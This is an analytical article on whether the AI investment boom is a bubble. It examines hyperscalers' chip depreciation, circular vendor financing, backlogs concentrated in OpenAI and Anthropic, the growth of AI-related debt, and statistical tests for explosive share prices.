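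In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers of overstating their profits by depreciating computing equipment too slowly. He wrote on X that they had lengthened the equipment's assumed life even though Nvidia brings out new chips every two to three years. The Albany Advertiser quotes him calling the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that it would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. By 2028, he estimated, Oracle would be overstating its earnings by 26.9% and Meta by 20.8%, according to The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech's Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings*.

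Burry made his estimate before the companies set their 2026 plans, and the amounts involved have since grown. Microsoft said in July that roughly two-thirds of its quarterly capital spending went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. If that share holds for the roughly $730 billion the four hyperscalers plan to spend this year, they are buying about $487 billion of such equipment. A full year of depreciation on it is $81 billion with a six-year life, $97 billion with five years and $162 billion with three. If the companies assume six years and the chips last three, reported depreciation on the 2026 purchases alone will be about $81 billion too low in both 2027 and 2028. The total for those two years is nearly as much as Burry expected from all purchases over three years.

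Burry is right about the direction of the changes. Cooper (2026) reports in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that companies commonly assumed servers would last three or four years and now assume five or six, and that most of them lengthened the period more than once. Amazon is a recent exception. In early 2025, it cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster. In the same round of results, Meta raised the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years.

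Burry's supporters say that contradiction shows managers pick whichever number they like. Cooper disagrees, because accounting rules base the depreciation period on how long a particular company expects to use an asset, and two companies can have different plans for the same chip. A company that replaces its chips early should also subtract their expected resale price from the cost it depreciates. If it buys a chip for $100 and expects to sell it for $40 after three years, it charges $20 a year, the same as a company that keeps the chip for five years and expects no resale value.

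Cooper also argues that managers have a reason to be realistic about how long equipment will last, since a mistake eventually shows up as a loss. Amazon recorded about $920 million of charges on equipment that it decided to retire early. But the loss can arrive late and all at once, because a company that changes its estimate does not revise earlier profits. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips, expects them to last six years, and discovers after three that they will last only four. It has already charged $50 billion against profit, so it must charge the other $50 billion in the fourth year, three times the previous annual charge. Investors who bought the shares during the first three years relied on profits that were too high by about $8 billion a year.

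The rules also don't always force a company to recognise a fall in value. Rajgopal (2026) explains in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that under US rules a company writes equipment down only if the undiscounted cash it expects from the equipment is less than the equipment's value in the accounts. If a group of chips is recorded at $60 million and should bring in $61 million over the next four years, the company writes nothing down, although the chips are worth about $48 million at a 10% discount rate.

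Cooper thinks the more serious problem is that US rules let companies apply one lifespan to equipment whose parts wear out at different speeds. For example, a $100 server might have $75 of chips that last four years and $25 of casing, power supply and cooling that last ten. Depreciating the parts separately gives an expense of $21.25 a year at first. Depreciating the whole server over its average life, which is five and a half years when weighted by cost, gives $18.18 a year. Early profits are therefore too high even though the company has estimated every lifespan correctly.

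Microsoft is also lengthening the life it assumes for data-centre buildings from 15 years to 25, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. Amy Hood, its finance chief, expects "a minimal benefit" to this year's operating income, according to CFO Dive. The larger effect is on reported capital spending, because companies count a lease as a purchase only if it covers most of the asset's life. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a building expected to last 15 years, but only 60% of the life of one expected to last 25. More of Microsoft's future leases will therefore count as ordinary rent, which is why its 2026 spending plan fell from about $190 billion to $175 billion. The company didn't cancel any data centres to make that reduction, so anyone who tracks overinvestment through capital spending alone would have mistaken it for restraint.

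### What older chips still earn

The companies reply that old chips are still heavily used. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2025 that chips it had shipped six years earlier were running at full capacity. According to Rajgopal, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued a year later that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Burry had already rejected this reasoning. Webull reports that he thinks people who point to fully booked old chips are confusing physical use with economic value.

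AI chips can survive more than three years of heavy use. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) describes Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer whose operators use its processors intensively for five to six years, with the machines busy 85–94% of the time, and then move them to lighter work for several more years. This doesn't show that a six-year-old chip earns a commercial return, since a public research centre doesn't need to make one.

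Used-chip prices are better evidence of a chip's economic value than its book value is. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of building computers from discarded processors, collected prices from eBay listings up to March 2026. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, had lost 99.4% of its launch price and cost $60. The A100, released in 2020, had lost 84.2% and cost $1,900. A company that bought an A100 at launch and assumed a six-year life would have written off nearly all of it by March 2026, leaving its book value below the market price. With a three-year life, the book value would have reached zero in 2023.

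That supports the hyperscalers, but only for chips they bought early. Buyers start depreciating a chip when they put it to work, but it starts becoming obsolete when Nvidia releases it. A company that bought an A100 two years after its release, at the launch price of about $12,000, would still value it at over $4,000 on a six-year schedule, more than twice the eBay price. The market for used chips is also thin, as Rajgopal warns, and a shortage can temporarily raise prices. *DumpsterCluster* itself predicts that data centres will phase out many of their chips after about three years.

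Rental prices can look even more favourable to the companies. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that a data centre filled with Nvidia's NVL72 racks, each holding 72 AI processors, would pay for itself in about a year at on-demand prices, which customers pay when they have no long contract. If so, it would hardly matter whether the chips lasted three years or six. But a rack costs about $3 million. If that is two-thirds of the total cost, a one-year payback requires the owner to collect about $7 an hour from every processor, day and night, on top of operating costs. Large customers usually negotiate prices much lower than the on-demand rate. Boston Consulting Group's figures for a gigawatt of capacity imply a payback of about five years, so the investment would lose money if the chips lasted only three.

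The rent an old chip earns depends on what newer chips can do. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) defines economic depreciation as the fall in an asset's rental value as it ages, and applies this to AI models. A model's abilities don't wear out, so any loss of value comes from competitors releasing better models. Chips do wear out, but they too probably lose more value to obsolescence than to wear.

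Electricity shortages can shorten a chip's useful life, even as they keep computing capacity scarce and rents high. Suppose a data centre has one megawatt of power and its old chips bring in $5 million a year after operating costs. New chips would cost $30 million, use the same megawatt and bring in $15 million a year. At a 10% discount rate, the extra $10 million a year is worth about $38 million over five years, so the owner should replace the old chips even though they still work and make money. If the data centre had spare power, the owner would run both.

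Nadella's point about software has some support. Microsoft told investors in July that it had quadrupled the work its equipment could do for its Copilot assistants since the start of the year. The *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), from October, reports a further gain of more than 50% in one quarter. But much of this software improvement helps new chips as well as old ones. If every company can produce more from its equipment, competition will pass some of the benefit to customers, and old chips will earn less per hour of work.

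Rajgopal, an accounting professor, separates the accounting question from the investment question. A company can depreciate its chips over a sensible period and still earn less on them than investors require. If Burry is right about depreciation, today's reported profits are too high, but the data centres could still be worth the money. Rajgopal tried to reconstruct Meta's collection of chips from public data. He chose Meta because it doesn't rent its computing power to outsiders and has published more about its chips than its rivals have. He wants companies to disclose enough for investors to test each question.

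### How fast the charges are rising

Much of the cost of Alphabet's capital spending has yet to reduce its reported profit. In the third quarter of 2026, its capital spending rose 114% from a year earlier to $51.4 billion, while its depreciation rose 49% to $8.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Alphabet recorded 16 cents of depreciation for each dollar of capital spending, down from 23 cents a year before. Part of the gap is due to construction time, since depreciation begins only when a building or chip is ready for use.

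Accepting Burry's criticism would reduce profits only modestly at the current level of depreciation. Doubling Alphabet's entire depreciation charge, as if everything it owns lasted half as long, would have cut its third-quarter operating income of $40.6 billion by about a fifth. But the charge will grow quickly even if spending does not. Suppose Alphabet spends $51.4 billion in each of the next four quarters, two-thirds of it on equipment that lasts six years and the rest on buildings that last 25. Once everything is running, that year of purchases will add about $6.4 billion to quarterly depreciation. The total would rise to nearly $15 billion, minus the depreciation on older equipment that reaches the end of its assumed life. If the new equipment were depreciated over three years instead, the purchases would add about $12 billion a quarter.

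Microsoft is also shifting its spending towards the assets that depreciate fastest. Short-lived equipment made up roughly three-quarters of its $45.2 billion of capital spending in the quarter to September, up from two-thirds of $41 billion in the previous quarter. Its purchases of this equipment rose from about $27 billion to $34 billion. At a six-year life, $34 billion of processors adds about $5.7 billion a year to depreciation, whereas the same amount spent on buildings would add $1.4 billion.

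So far, Microsoft's revenue has grown fast enough to absorb the charges. Azure, its cloud-computing business, grew 48% in the quarter, and the company's operating income rose 21%. The gross margin of its wider cloud business, which includes Azure, slipped to 66%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs. Hood attributed the decline to Azure's growing share of sales and said that Azure's own margin had improved.

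## Who pays for the spending, and whether demand is independent

Nvidia's profits will last only as long as its customers keep ordering, and that depends partly on where the customers get their money. Demand is durable if customers pay from their own income or savings and would keep buying without new money from investors. A law firm that pays for an AI research tool out of its fees meets that test, though it may still cancel if it decides the tool is useless. A start-up that buys the same tool with venture capital doesn't meet it, and neither does a model developer that rents computing power with money from a share sale, a loan or its own supplier.

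Suppose a developer spends $100 million on cloud computing and has no other costs. It raises $40 million by selling shares and gets $60 million from customers, but $15 million of that comes from start-ups that are also funded by investors. Only the other $45 million comes from durable demand. The cloud company reports $100 million of revenue regardless of where the developer got the money. If investors turned against AI, the cloud company could lose more than half of that revenue, even if the developer's other customers kept spending the same amount.

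Investor-funded demand is real, and most young companies spend other people's money before they earn much of their own. But this funding makes profits depend on share prices. When AI shares rise, developers can raise more money and rent more computing, cloud companies buy more chips, and Nvidia's profits go up. An analyst who then cites those profits to show that AI shares are fairly priced is reasoning partly in a circle, because the rise in share prices helped produce the profits.

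### A circular deal, step by step

In circular financing, a supplier or investor funds a customer that then buys from it. Nvidia and OpenAI announced the best-known example in September 2025. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI put at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems to work. The companies never completed that plan, and in early 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares instead. With Oracle as the cloud provider, the money moves like this:

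1. Nvidia pays OpenAI $30 billion and receives shares.
2. OpenAI pays Oracle for computing power, under a contract worth about $300 billion over several years.
3. Oracle borrows money, builds data centres and fills many of them with Nvidia's processors.
4. Nvidia reports the processor sales as revenue, and more than half of that revenue as profit.

Nobody can trace a particular dollar through this loop, because OpenAI mixes Nvidia's money with subscription revenue and other investors' money. But Nvidia's money could cover only a small part of OpenAI's purchases. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026) counts $730.4 billion in computing contracts signed by OpenAI. Nvidia's $30 billion would pay for about 4% of that, and the original $100 billion would have paid for 14%. Most of the uncertainty is about who will pay for the rest.

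The loop can still distort Nvidia's accounts. Suppose all $30 billion came back as chip orders, and the chips cost Nvidia $12 billion to make. Nvidia would report a profit of $18 billion, but in substance it would have swapped chips that cost it $12 billion for OpenAI shares. If the shares are worth $30 billion, the profit is real. If they turn out to be worth $10 billion, Nvidia has lost $2 billion overall. Its accounts would show an $18 billion operating profit in one year and a $20 billion investment loss in a later one. Shareholders who paid 18 times earnings for that profit and dismissed the loss as a one-off would have paid far too much.

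### Ordinary vendor finance and inflated revenue

Suppliers often help customers pay. Car makers lend to drivers, and aircraft makers help airlines finance jets. This practice, called vendor finance, is ordinary if the buyer can repay from its own earnings, the terms are close to what an outside lender would offer, and the seller sets aside money to cover losses from customers who don't pay.

A seller's investment in its customer inflates the seller's revenue if it overpays for the shares. If Nvidia paid $30 billion for OpenAI shares worth $20 billion, the other $10 billion would be a disguised discount on its chips. Under US accounting rules, a seller must subtract such an overpayment from revenue, but OpenAI isn't listed, so outsiders can't easily check what its shares are worth. Amazon and SoftBank bought shares in the same funding round, which is some evidence that Nvidia paid a market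 price, although Amazon's purchase is weaker evidence because it also sells computing to OpenAI.

A deal can also mislead investors without breaking any rule. If the customer would not have ordered without the supplier's money, and cannot order again without more of it, the revenue is correctly stated but won't recur. For someone valuing the supplier's shares, assuming that it will recur is a more expensive mistake than missing a broken rule.

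Chip makers also support sales by guaranteeing a minimum resale value for the processors that secure a customer's loan, a practice described in the Federal Reserve's November 2026 financial stability report, according to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*. Suppose a small cloud company borrows to buy $1 billion of processors, and the chip maker guarantees that they will resell for at least $400 million after three years. If they sell for only $250 million, the chip maker owes $150 million. It reports the sale today but pays later, probably when a glut has also cut its new orders. In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, warned that chip makers' stakes in their customers risk "the same asset being pledged multiple times", according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026).

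### Backlogs that depend on two customers

Cloud companies often answer doubts about demand by citing their revenue backlogs. A revenue backlog is a company's own total of future revenue under committed contracts. Accountants use a stricter measure, remaining performance obligations, which covers the part of signed contracts that a company has not yet delivered and counted as revenue. The two are often close. *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (Sean, 2026) puts the backlog of CoreWeave, which rents out AI processors, at $132.5 billion at the end of September and its remaining performance obligations at $132.3 billion. Customers had paid about $10 billion of that in advance, and the rest depends on their ability to pay later.

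Oracle's backlog was $664 billion in September (Moadel, 2026, *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B*). If that includes all of OpenAI's $300 billion contract, then OpenAI, which has never made a profit, accounts for about 45% of the backlog.

AIStockWire counts $1.57 trillion of signed contracts for AI computing across the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the total, including $671.5 billion for Anthropic. Microsoft, the next largest buyer, has signed for $70.9 billion. The count uses face values and includes the maximum amounts of flexible deals, so actual payments may be lower.

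The contracts also vary in how firm they are. Anthropic's share-sale documents set minimum payments of about $276 billion: $121 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $45 billion for Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes the money even if it leaves the capacity idle. But Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver, and it can end a contract if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the cancellation terms for most of its contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much of Oracle's backlog would remain if OpenAI had a bad year.

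Even a contract that the customer can't cancel depends on the customer's ability to pay. If the two developers' contracts ran evenly over six years, they would cost about $234 billion a year, more than twice the companies' combined annualised revenue of roughly $110 billion. If computing took half of their revenue, they would need about $467 billion in revenue a year. To reach that in three years, their combined revenue would have to grow 62% a year. Anthropic has grown faster than that, but OpenAI's revenue was flat this autumn.

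Investors already treat the suppliers' shares partly as a bet on OpenAI. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported the correction that cut OpenAI's annualised revenue from $70 billion to $50 billion without any change in what customers paid. CoreWeave's shares fell by 8% that day, Oracle's by 6% and Nvidia's by 3% (Cape Fear Advisors, *Adding It Up*, 2026). Other news may have contributed, but if a supplier had thousands of independent customers, its shares probably wouldn't fall this much over a revised figure for one of them.

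Some suppliers have almost no other business. The same article puts the commitments behind Nscale, a data-centre company, at 3,133 times its annual revenue.

This concentration doesn't prove that demand is weak. OpenAI and Anthropic resell computing to a very large number of people and businesses, so a backlog that depends on these two companies can be sound if their customers buy enough. But then the evidence for durable demand is what those customers pay, and the backlog adds little to it.

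### From cash to debt

Until 2026, the hyperscalers paid for most of their data centres from their own profits. In January 2026, Federal Reserve staff were still more worried about share prices than about technology companies' debt, according to *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* (Ma, 2026). The same month, the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) predicted that the companies' plans would outgrow their cash and force them to borrow.

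Alphabet's operations brought in about $42 billion in the third quarter, less than its capital spending, so its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. It still reported a profit of $26.2 billion because most of the cost of the new equipment has yet to appear as depreciation. The Next Web reported in October that Meta's free cash flow had also turned negative. Either company could reverse this by building less, but a company short of cash for its daily business could not.

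In its November report, the Bank of England expects hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales to more than double this year, to over $305 billion, or about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank counts more hyperscalers than the usual four, including Oracle and SpaceX (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). Wider counts give larger totals. Landoni and Wang cite a Financial Times figure of about $466 billion for all AI-related corporate debt by October, compared with $101 billion in 2025. Bloomberg's count is nearly $368 billion, according to 董's *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*. The Federal Reserve's figure is more than $680 billion, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026).

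| Source of the count | What it covers | Total for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Hyperscalers' AI-related bonds, full-year estimate | over $305 billion |
| Bloomberg | Bonds from cloud companies and data-centre developers, to late October | nearly $368 billion |
| Financial Times | AI-related corporate debt, to October | about $466 billion |
| Federal Reserve | Debt tied to advanced computing, to October | over $680 billion |

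Even the Federal Reserve's total leaves out some private placements, which are debts that a company sells directly to a few large investors, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The Fed also found that borrowing for advanced computing grew from less than 6% of investment-grade bond sales by non-financial companies in 2023 to about 31% this year.

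The hyperscalers still pay for most of their building with cash. The largest companies, including Oracle, are spending more than $800 billion in 2026, so $305 billion of bonds would cover less than two-fifths of it, even if they spent all of the borrowed money on data centres.

Lenders are charging more for AI debt, but the rates don't suggest alarm about the largest borrowers. In October, AI-related bonds paid about 1.15 percentage points more than government bonds, compared with 0.78 for US investment-grade bonds overall, according to *AI 투자에 美 회사채 발행 역대 최대...올해 1.76조 달러* (정, 2026). Data-centre developers paid up to 7.2% on investment-grade bonds. Investors sold CoreWeave's lower-rated bonds heavily that month, and the cost of insuring Meta's and Oracle's debt against default rose sharply.

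### Commitments outside the balance sheet

Bonds show only part of the borrowing, because a hyperscaler can also get a data centre without borrowing in its own name. A developer sets up a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, to own the building. The hyperscaler signs a long lease, and the vehicle borrows against the promised rent. Lenders accept a fairly low interest rate because the rent comes from one of the richest companies in the world. The hyperscaler doesn't record the lease as a liability until the lease starts, so its accounts show neither the loan nor the capital spending.

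A company that leases instead of building reports higher free cash flow today and lower free cash flow for years afterwards. Comparing hyperscalers' share prices with their free cash flow, without adjusting for the leases, makes the companies that lease the most look cheaper than they are.

The Federal Reserve found that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle together had more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started. It also found that they had more than $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which require a buyer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. Their recorded debt should exceed $800 billion by the end of the year.

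The Bank of England estimates hyperscalers' total exposure at just over $4 trillion, which combines their existing debt with leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The figure is the total they could have to pay, not the losses expected.

These totals also overstate the burden because they add up payments due over many years without discounting them. Rent of $1 trillion paid evenly over 15 years would be worth about $650 billion today at a 6% interest rate. Some guarantees will never cost anything, and the companies will receive computing power in return, which they can use or sell if demand holds up.

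If it doesn't, the losses will reach people who own no AI shares. The riskier parts of developers' debt are held by life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the industry, according to the Fed. Lending to AI firms makes up 8% of all private credit, according to BIS figures in Universal Asset Owners' *BIS paper says off-balance-sheet AI debt concentrates risk on a few hyperscalers*. The BIS bulletin it describes, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), traces how off-balance-sheet vehicles turn hyperscalers' leases into rated debt. An insurer could hold bonds from a dozen data centres and think its risks are well spread, even though three or four tenants pay all the rent.

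The Bank of England calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thinks trouble in one market is now more likely to spread to others. It also found that spillovers from this year's market swings had been limited and that Britain's financial system was resilient.

### Minsky's three kinds of borrower

The economist Hyman Minsky sorted borrowers by how they expect to repay. Hedge borrowers (the term is unrelated to hedge funds) can pay the interest and repay the loan from the cash their business produces. Speculative borrowers can pay the interest but must take out a new loan when the old one falls due. Ponzi borrowers can't pay the interest, so they depend on borrowing more or selling assets at a higher price. Minsky used the Ponzi label for honest businesses as well as frauds. He argued that long booms make lenders and borrowers confident, so an economy drifts from hedge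 borrowing towards the riskier kinds.

Hyperscalers as a group are still hedge borrowers, meaning they can pay both interest and principal from the cash their operations generate. Repaying the seven companies' $800 billion of debt over ten years at 6.2% interest would cost about $130 billion in the first year. Alphabet's operations alone generate about $170 billion in cash a year at the third quarter's pace. Oracle is the weakest of the seven because its profits are much smaller relative to its building plans.

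A specialist data-centre company can move between Minsky's categories without borrowing more. A company that built a $10 billion data centre and borrowed $8 billion of the cost at 9% would earn about $3.56 billion a year and spend $1.64 billion on operating costs, based on Boston Consulting Group's figures. Interest would be $0.72 billion in the first year, and repaying the loan over six years would take $1.78 billion a year, including interest.

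| Rental prices | Cash left after operating costs | Kind of borrower |
|---|---|---|
| As planned | $1.92 billion | Hedge |
| 30% lower | $0.86 billion | Speculative |
| 40% lower | $0.50 billion | Ponzi |

Long contracts protect the company from such a fall if its customers keep paying. If the contract ends after three years and the loan lasts six, the company is a hedge borrower only as long as rents stay high enough to cover its interest and principal payments.

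Model developers look most like Ponzi borrowers, since OpenAI has never made a profit and needs new money to meet its commitments. But most of that money has come from selling shares, and shareholders can't demand interest or repayment. A developer can therefore survive losses that would bankrupt a company with large loans. Computing contracts weaken this protection. Anthropic must pay three cloud companies at least $276 billion whether or not its customers keep paying, much as it would have to repay a debt.

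The change since January fits the start of the drift Minsky described. But his theory is about how fragile a boom becomes, and a fragile company's shares can still be fairly priced.

### Whether debt shows that prices are too high

Landoni and Wang list three signs of a bubble: share prices that imply implausible dividend growth, capital spending that would take implausible revenue growth to repay, and a large rise in debt-funded investment. They think the three together would be stronger evidence than high share prices alone. Debt has risen, but the increase by itself mostly shows how severe a fall would be.

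Suppose a company's assets are worth $100 and its shares are fairly priced. If the company has no debt and its assets lose 20% of their value, shareholders lose 20%. If it owes $60, the shares are worth only $40, and the same $20 fall in assets costs shareholders half their money. Debt makes the loss larger, but the shares were fairly priced in both cases.

Debt makes a crash weaker evidence of an earlier bubble, because borrowers who have to repay quickly may sell shares for less than they are worth. The Bank of England found that hedge funds had amplified recent market moves by reducing their borrowing. In one week of November, Nasdaq-listed companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value, and prices then partly recovered.

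In January, *Financing the AI boom* warned that share prices "have run far ahead of debt market pricing". If lenders are nervous and shareholders aren't, one group may be wrong. But lenders can also be nervous about a firm whose shares are fairly priced, because the two groups are buying different things. Consider a firm with a one-in-four chance of being worth $1,000 and otherwise worth nothing. Ignoring interest and any premium for risk, its shares are worth $250. A lender would need a promise of $200 back on a $50 loan, because three times out of four the firm will pay nothing.

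Debt affects share prices when it pays for orders that investors mistake for lasting demand. If lenders refused new loans to data-centre developers, the developers would order fewer chips, and today's forecasts of Nvidia's profits would be too high. Heavy borrowing can also raise the discount rate. The Bank of England thinks AI financing may be pushing up real interest rates worldwide. For the $100 share that pays $5 next year and grows by 5% a year, a rise in the discount rate from 10% to 11% cuts the value to $83. Investors may already have allowed for both effects, so neither shows that prices are too high.

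The usual reply to worries about debt is that the companies leading this boom are far stronger than the telecoms companies of 2000, many of which bought equipment with their suppliers' money and had few paying customers. The Federal Reserve thought the pace of investment might soon exceed that of the telecoms boom, but noted that strong cash flows had limited the hyperscalers' need to borrow, at least until this year. Neil Sun, a bond investor at RBC Global Asset Management, told Bloomberg in October that the large cloud companies were fundamentally sound and that demand for computing was still very strong.

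The evidence supports that reply for the four hyperscalers, but much less for the companies around them. A developer's debt looks safe when a hyperscaler has signed a lease, but the lease may end before the debt does. Oracle's backlog looks large because of its contract with OpenAI, which still has to find the money to pay. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in November that the opacity of such arrangements could worsen a sell-off, because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

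A strong balance sheet also protects a company better than it protects investors who buy its shares regardless of price. Microsoft emerged from the dot-com crash with large profits and plenty of cash, but its share price didn't regain its 1999 high until 2016.

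## Statistical tests for explosive share prices

Every measure so far depends on a forecast of profits, revenue or loan repayments. Some econometricians try to avoid forecasts by studying only past prices. They look for explosive behaviour, in which a price grows faster than a random walk would. Unlike price-to-earnings ratios, their tests date the beginning and end of each episode, but the dates depend heavily on how the analyst sets up the test.

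### How the test works

The tests start with a regression of today's price on yesterday's:

Pₜ = μ + δ × Pₜ₋₁ + (terms for the last few price changes) + uₜ

Here μ is a constant and uₜ is what the other terms don't explain. The coefficient δ determines how a price change carries forward. Suppose news pushes a share price up by $10. If δ is 0.9, $9 of the rise remains the next day and about five cents after 50 days. If δ is 1, the price is a random walk and the whole $10 stays. If δ is 1.02, the $10 grows to $10.20 the next day and to about $27 after 50 days, because each rise leads to a larger one.

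Statisticians call a δ of exactly one a unit root. Most tests look for values below one, in the left tail of the distribution. Bubble tests look for values above one, so they are called right-tailed unit-root tests. An analyst runs one like this:

1. Take the first part of the data, perhaps the first year of daily prices, and estimate δ.
2. Calculate a statistic that measures how far the estimate is above one.
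3. Add another day of data, estimate δ again, and continue until the data run out.
4. Date the start of an explosive episode to the day the statistic rises above a threshold, and the end to the day it falls back below one.

Analysts usually set the threshold by simulating thousands of random walks and picking a value that the statistic exceeds in only 5% or 10% of them. Repeating the test as data arrive matters because a bubble that bursts can make the whole price history look like an ordinary random walk.

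Researchers often run these tests on the logarithm of the price, so that only accelerating percentage growth counts as explosive. This means the tests can miss slow bubbles. For example, the share from the first section that is worth $100 and trades at $120 grows in price by 5.8% in the first year and by 6.2% in the eleventh, when the bubble has reached a quarter of the price. No test could find such a slight acceleration in a share whose price often moves 2% in a day.

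Phillips, Wu and Yu (2007), in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*, ran the repeated test on the Nasdaq index from 1973 to 2005. They dated the start of the explosive episode to June 1995, a year and a half before Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan spoke of "irrational exuberance". They dated the end to August 2001, 17 months after the index peaked. Neither date would have helped an investor much. The index stood at about 930 in June 1995 and was still higher, at 1,114, at the bottom of the crash in October 2002.

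Their method works best when the data contain a single bubble. In *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013) extended it by varying the start of the data window as well as the end, and taking the largest statistic from all possible windows. With 50 years of monthly prices and a shortest window of about four years, the test requires more than 150,000 regressions. They applied it to the S&P 500's price relative to its dividends from 1871 to 2010. It identified the 1929 crash, the boom of 1954, the crash of October 1987, the dot-com bubble and the subprime crisis. The older method found only two episodes in the same data.

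The longer list also included the banking panic of 1907 and the stock market crash of 1974, when share prices were collapsing. *Testing for explosive bubbles* (2022), a review of these methods, notes that the newer test can detect crises as well as bubbles. Users have to look at the chart to see which it has detected.

### Twelve AI-exposed companies

Cornell University statisticians Abir Sarkar and Martin Wells adapted the older test for AI stocks in *Is There an AI Bubble?* because the test's usual thresholds assume that the typical size of a share's daily moves stays constant. AI stocks are much more volatile in some months than in others, so a turbulent month can push the statistic over a threshold meant for calmer data.

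Their preferred statistic is n × (δ − 1), where n is the number of days of data and δ is the estimated coefficient. It includes no measure of volatility, so only the thresholds account for it. They set these using simulated prices with changing volatility. For 1,000 trading days, or about four years, the threshold for the start of an explosive period is 0.69, which an estimated δ of 1.0007 would reach.

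Sarkar and Wells tested the Magnificent Seven along with TSMC, Broadcom, ASML, Micron and Palantir. For 2022–2026, the older test flags eleven of the twelve, and their test flags six: Nvidia, Alphabet, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron. For 2018–2020, the older test flags ten of the eleven companies with enough data, and their test flags only Tesla. They think it implausible that nearly every stock was in a bubble in both periods, and they take the shorter lists as a sign that their method is better.

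The thresholds may explain most of the difference between the two tests' results. According to the paper, the older test uses a threshold of log(log n) / 100, which is about 0.02 for 1,000 days. That is so close to zero that the test flags almost any share whose estimated δ is above one. The paper's estimates of δ for 2022–2026 are above one for every company except Tesla, the only company that the older test does not flag.

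Sarkar and Wells also calculated a 95% confidence interval for each company's δ, and only Micron's lay entirely above one. The same prices therefore give eleven, six or one explosive stocks, depending on how strict a standard of evidence the analyst uses.

Even the list of six probably includes some false alarms. The threshold allows about one random walk in ten to pass as explosive, so chance alone would produce about one false alarm among twelve stocks. The real number is likely higher because Sarkar and Wells chose the largest companies by market value in March 2026. Micron and Palantir qualified partly because their shares had soared, and a sample chosen this way will contain more accelerating prices than a random one.

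The paper describes the data as daily adjusted prices and doesn't mention logarithms. If Sarkar and Wells used dollar prices rather than their logarithms, ordinary compound growth could also trigger the test. A share price that rose about 19% a year with no daily noise, doubling in four years, would just reach the start threshold.

Three of the episodes had not ended when the data stopped in 2026. TSMC's began in September 2025, and Alphabet's and Micron's in October 2025. Chip shares have fallen since June 2026, so TSMC's and Micron's episodes may have ended by now. The Nasdaq index showed no explosive episode in 2020–2026, though the same method found one from April 1995 to September 2000. On this evidence, the AI boom has produced explosive prices in particular companies, mostly chip makers, rather than in the index as a whole, as the dot-com boom did.

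### Nvidia after its "collapse"

Nvidia is a hard case for the test. The paper's text dates Nvidia's bubble from November 2023 to September 2024, while two figure captions give January to August 2024. The older test finds an episode from June to November 2023, which Sarkar and Wells attribute to volatility. Nvidia's shares rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, two months after the later end date. By March 2026 the company was worth $4.49 trillion, about a quarter more than in November 2024.

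In Sarkar and Wells's model, an episode ends in a "collapse" when the price stops growing explosively and becomes a random walk again, starting from whatever level it has reached. The price doesn't have to fall, so a share that rises eightfold and stays there for good still counts as a bubble that collapsed. Phillips, Wu and Yu had assumed that the price drops back to near where it began, which Sarkar and Wells reject as unrealistic for shares that have risen so far.

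The end date also depends on a second threshold, log(n) / 2, which is always five times the start threshold. By September 2024 the data covered about 680 trading days, so the start threshold was 0.65 and the end threshold was 3.26. The statistic could therefore fall below 3.26, ending the episode, while still high enough to start one.

Sarkar and Wells use two thresholds, the first chosen so that a random walk rarely exceeds it and the second, which marks the end of an episode, so that an explosive price rarely falls below it. But the simulated values for the second threshold are erratic (−0.26 for 500 days of data, 1.94 for 650, 1.02 for 700 and 4.61 for 900), and the formula log(n) / 2 replaces them with a smooth curve. Nvidia's episode would probably have lasted longer if its end threshold had been the simulated value, which is between one and two.

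Their simulations also show that the dates can be far off when the explosive growth is weak. In one set, the true bubble ran from 50% to 65% of the way through the data. On average, the method dated it from 40% to 44%, so the estimated end came before the real bubble had begun. The method was still more accurate than the older one.

If Nvidia's shares were overpriced in early 2024 and the price never fell back, either their fundamental value has since risen to match the price or they are still overpriced. The test can't distinguish these cases, or rule out that the price was fair all along.

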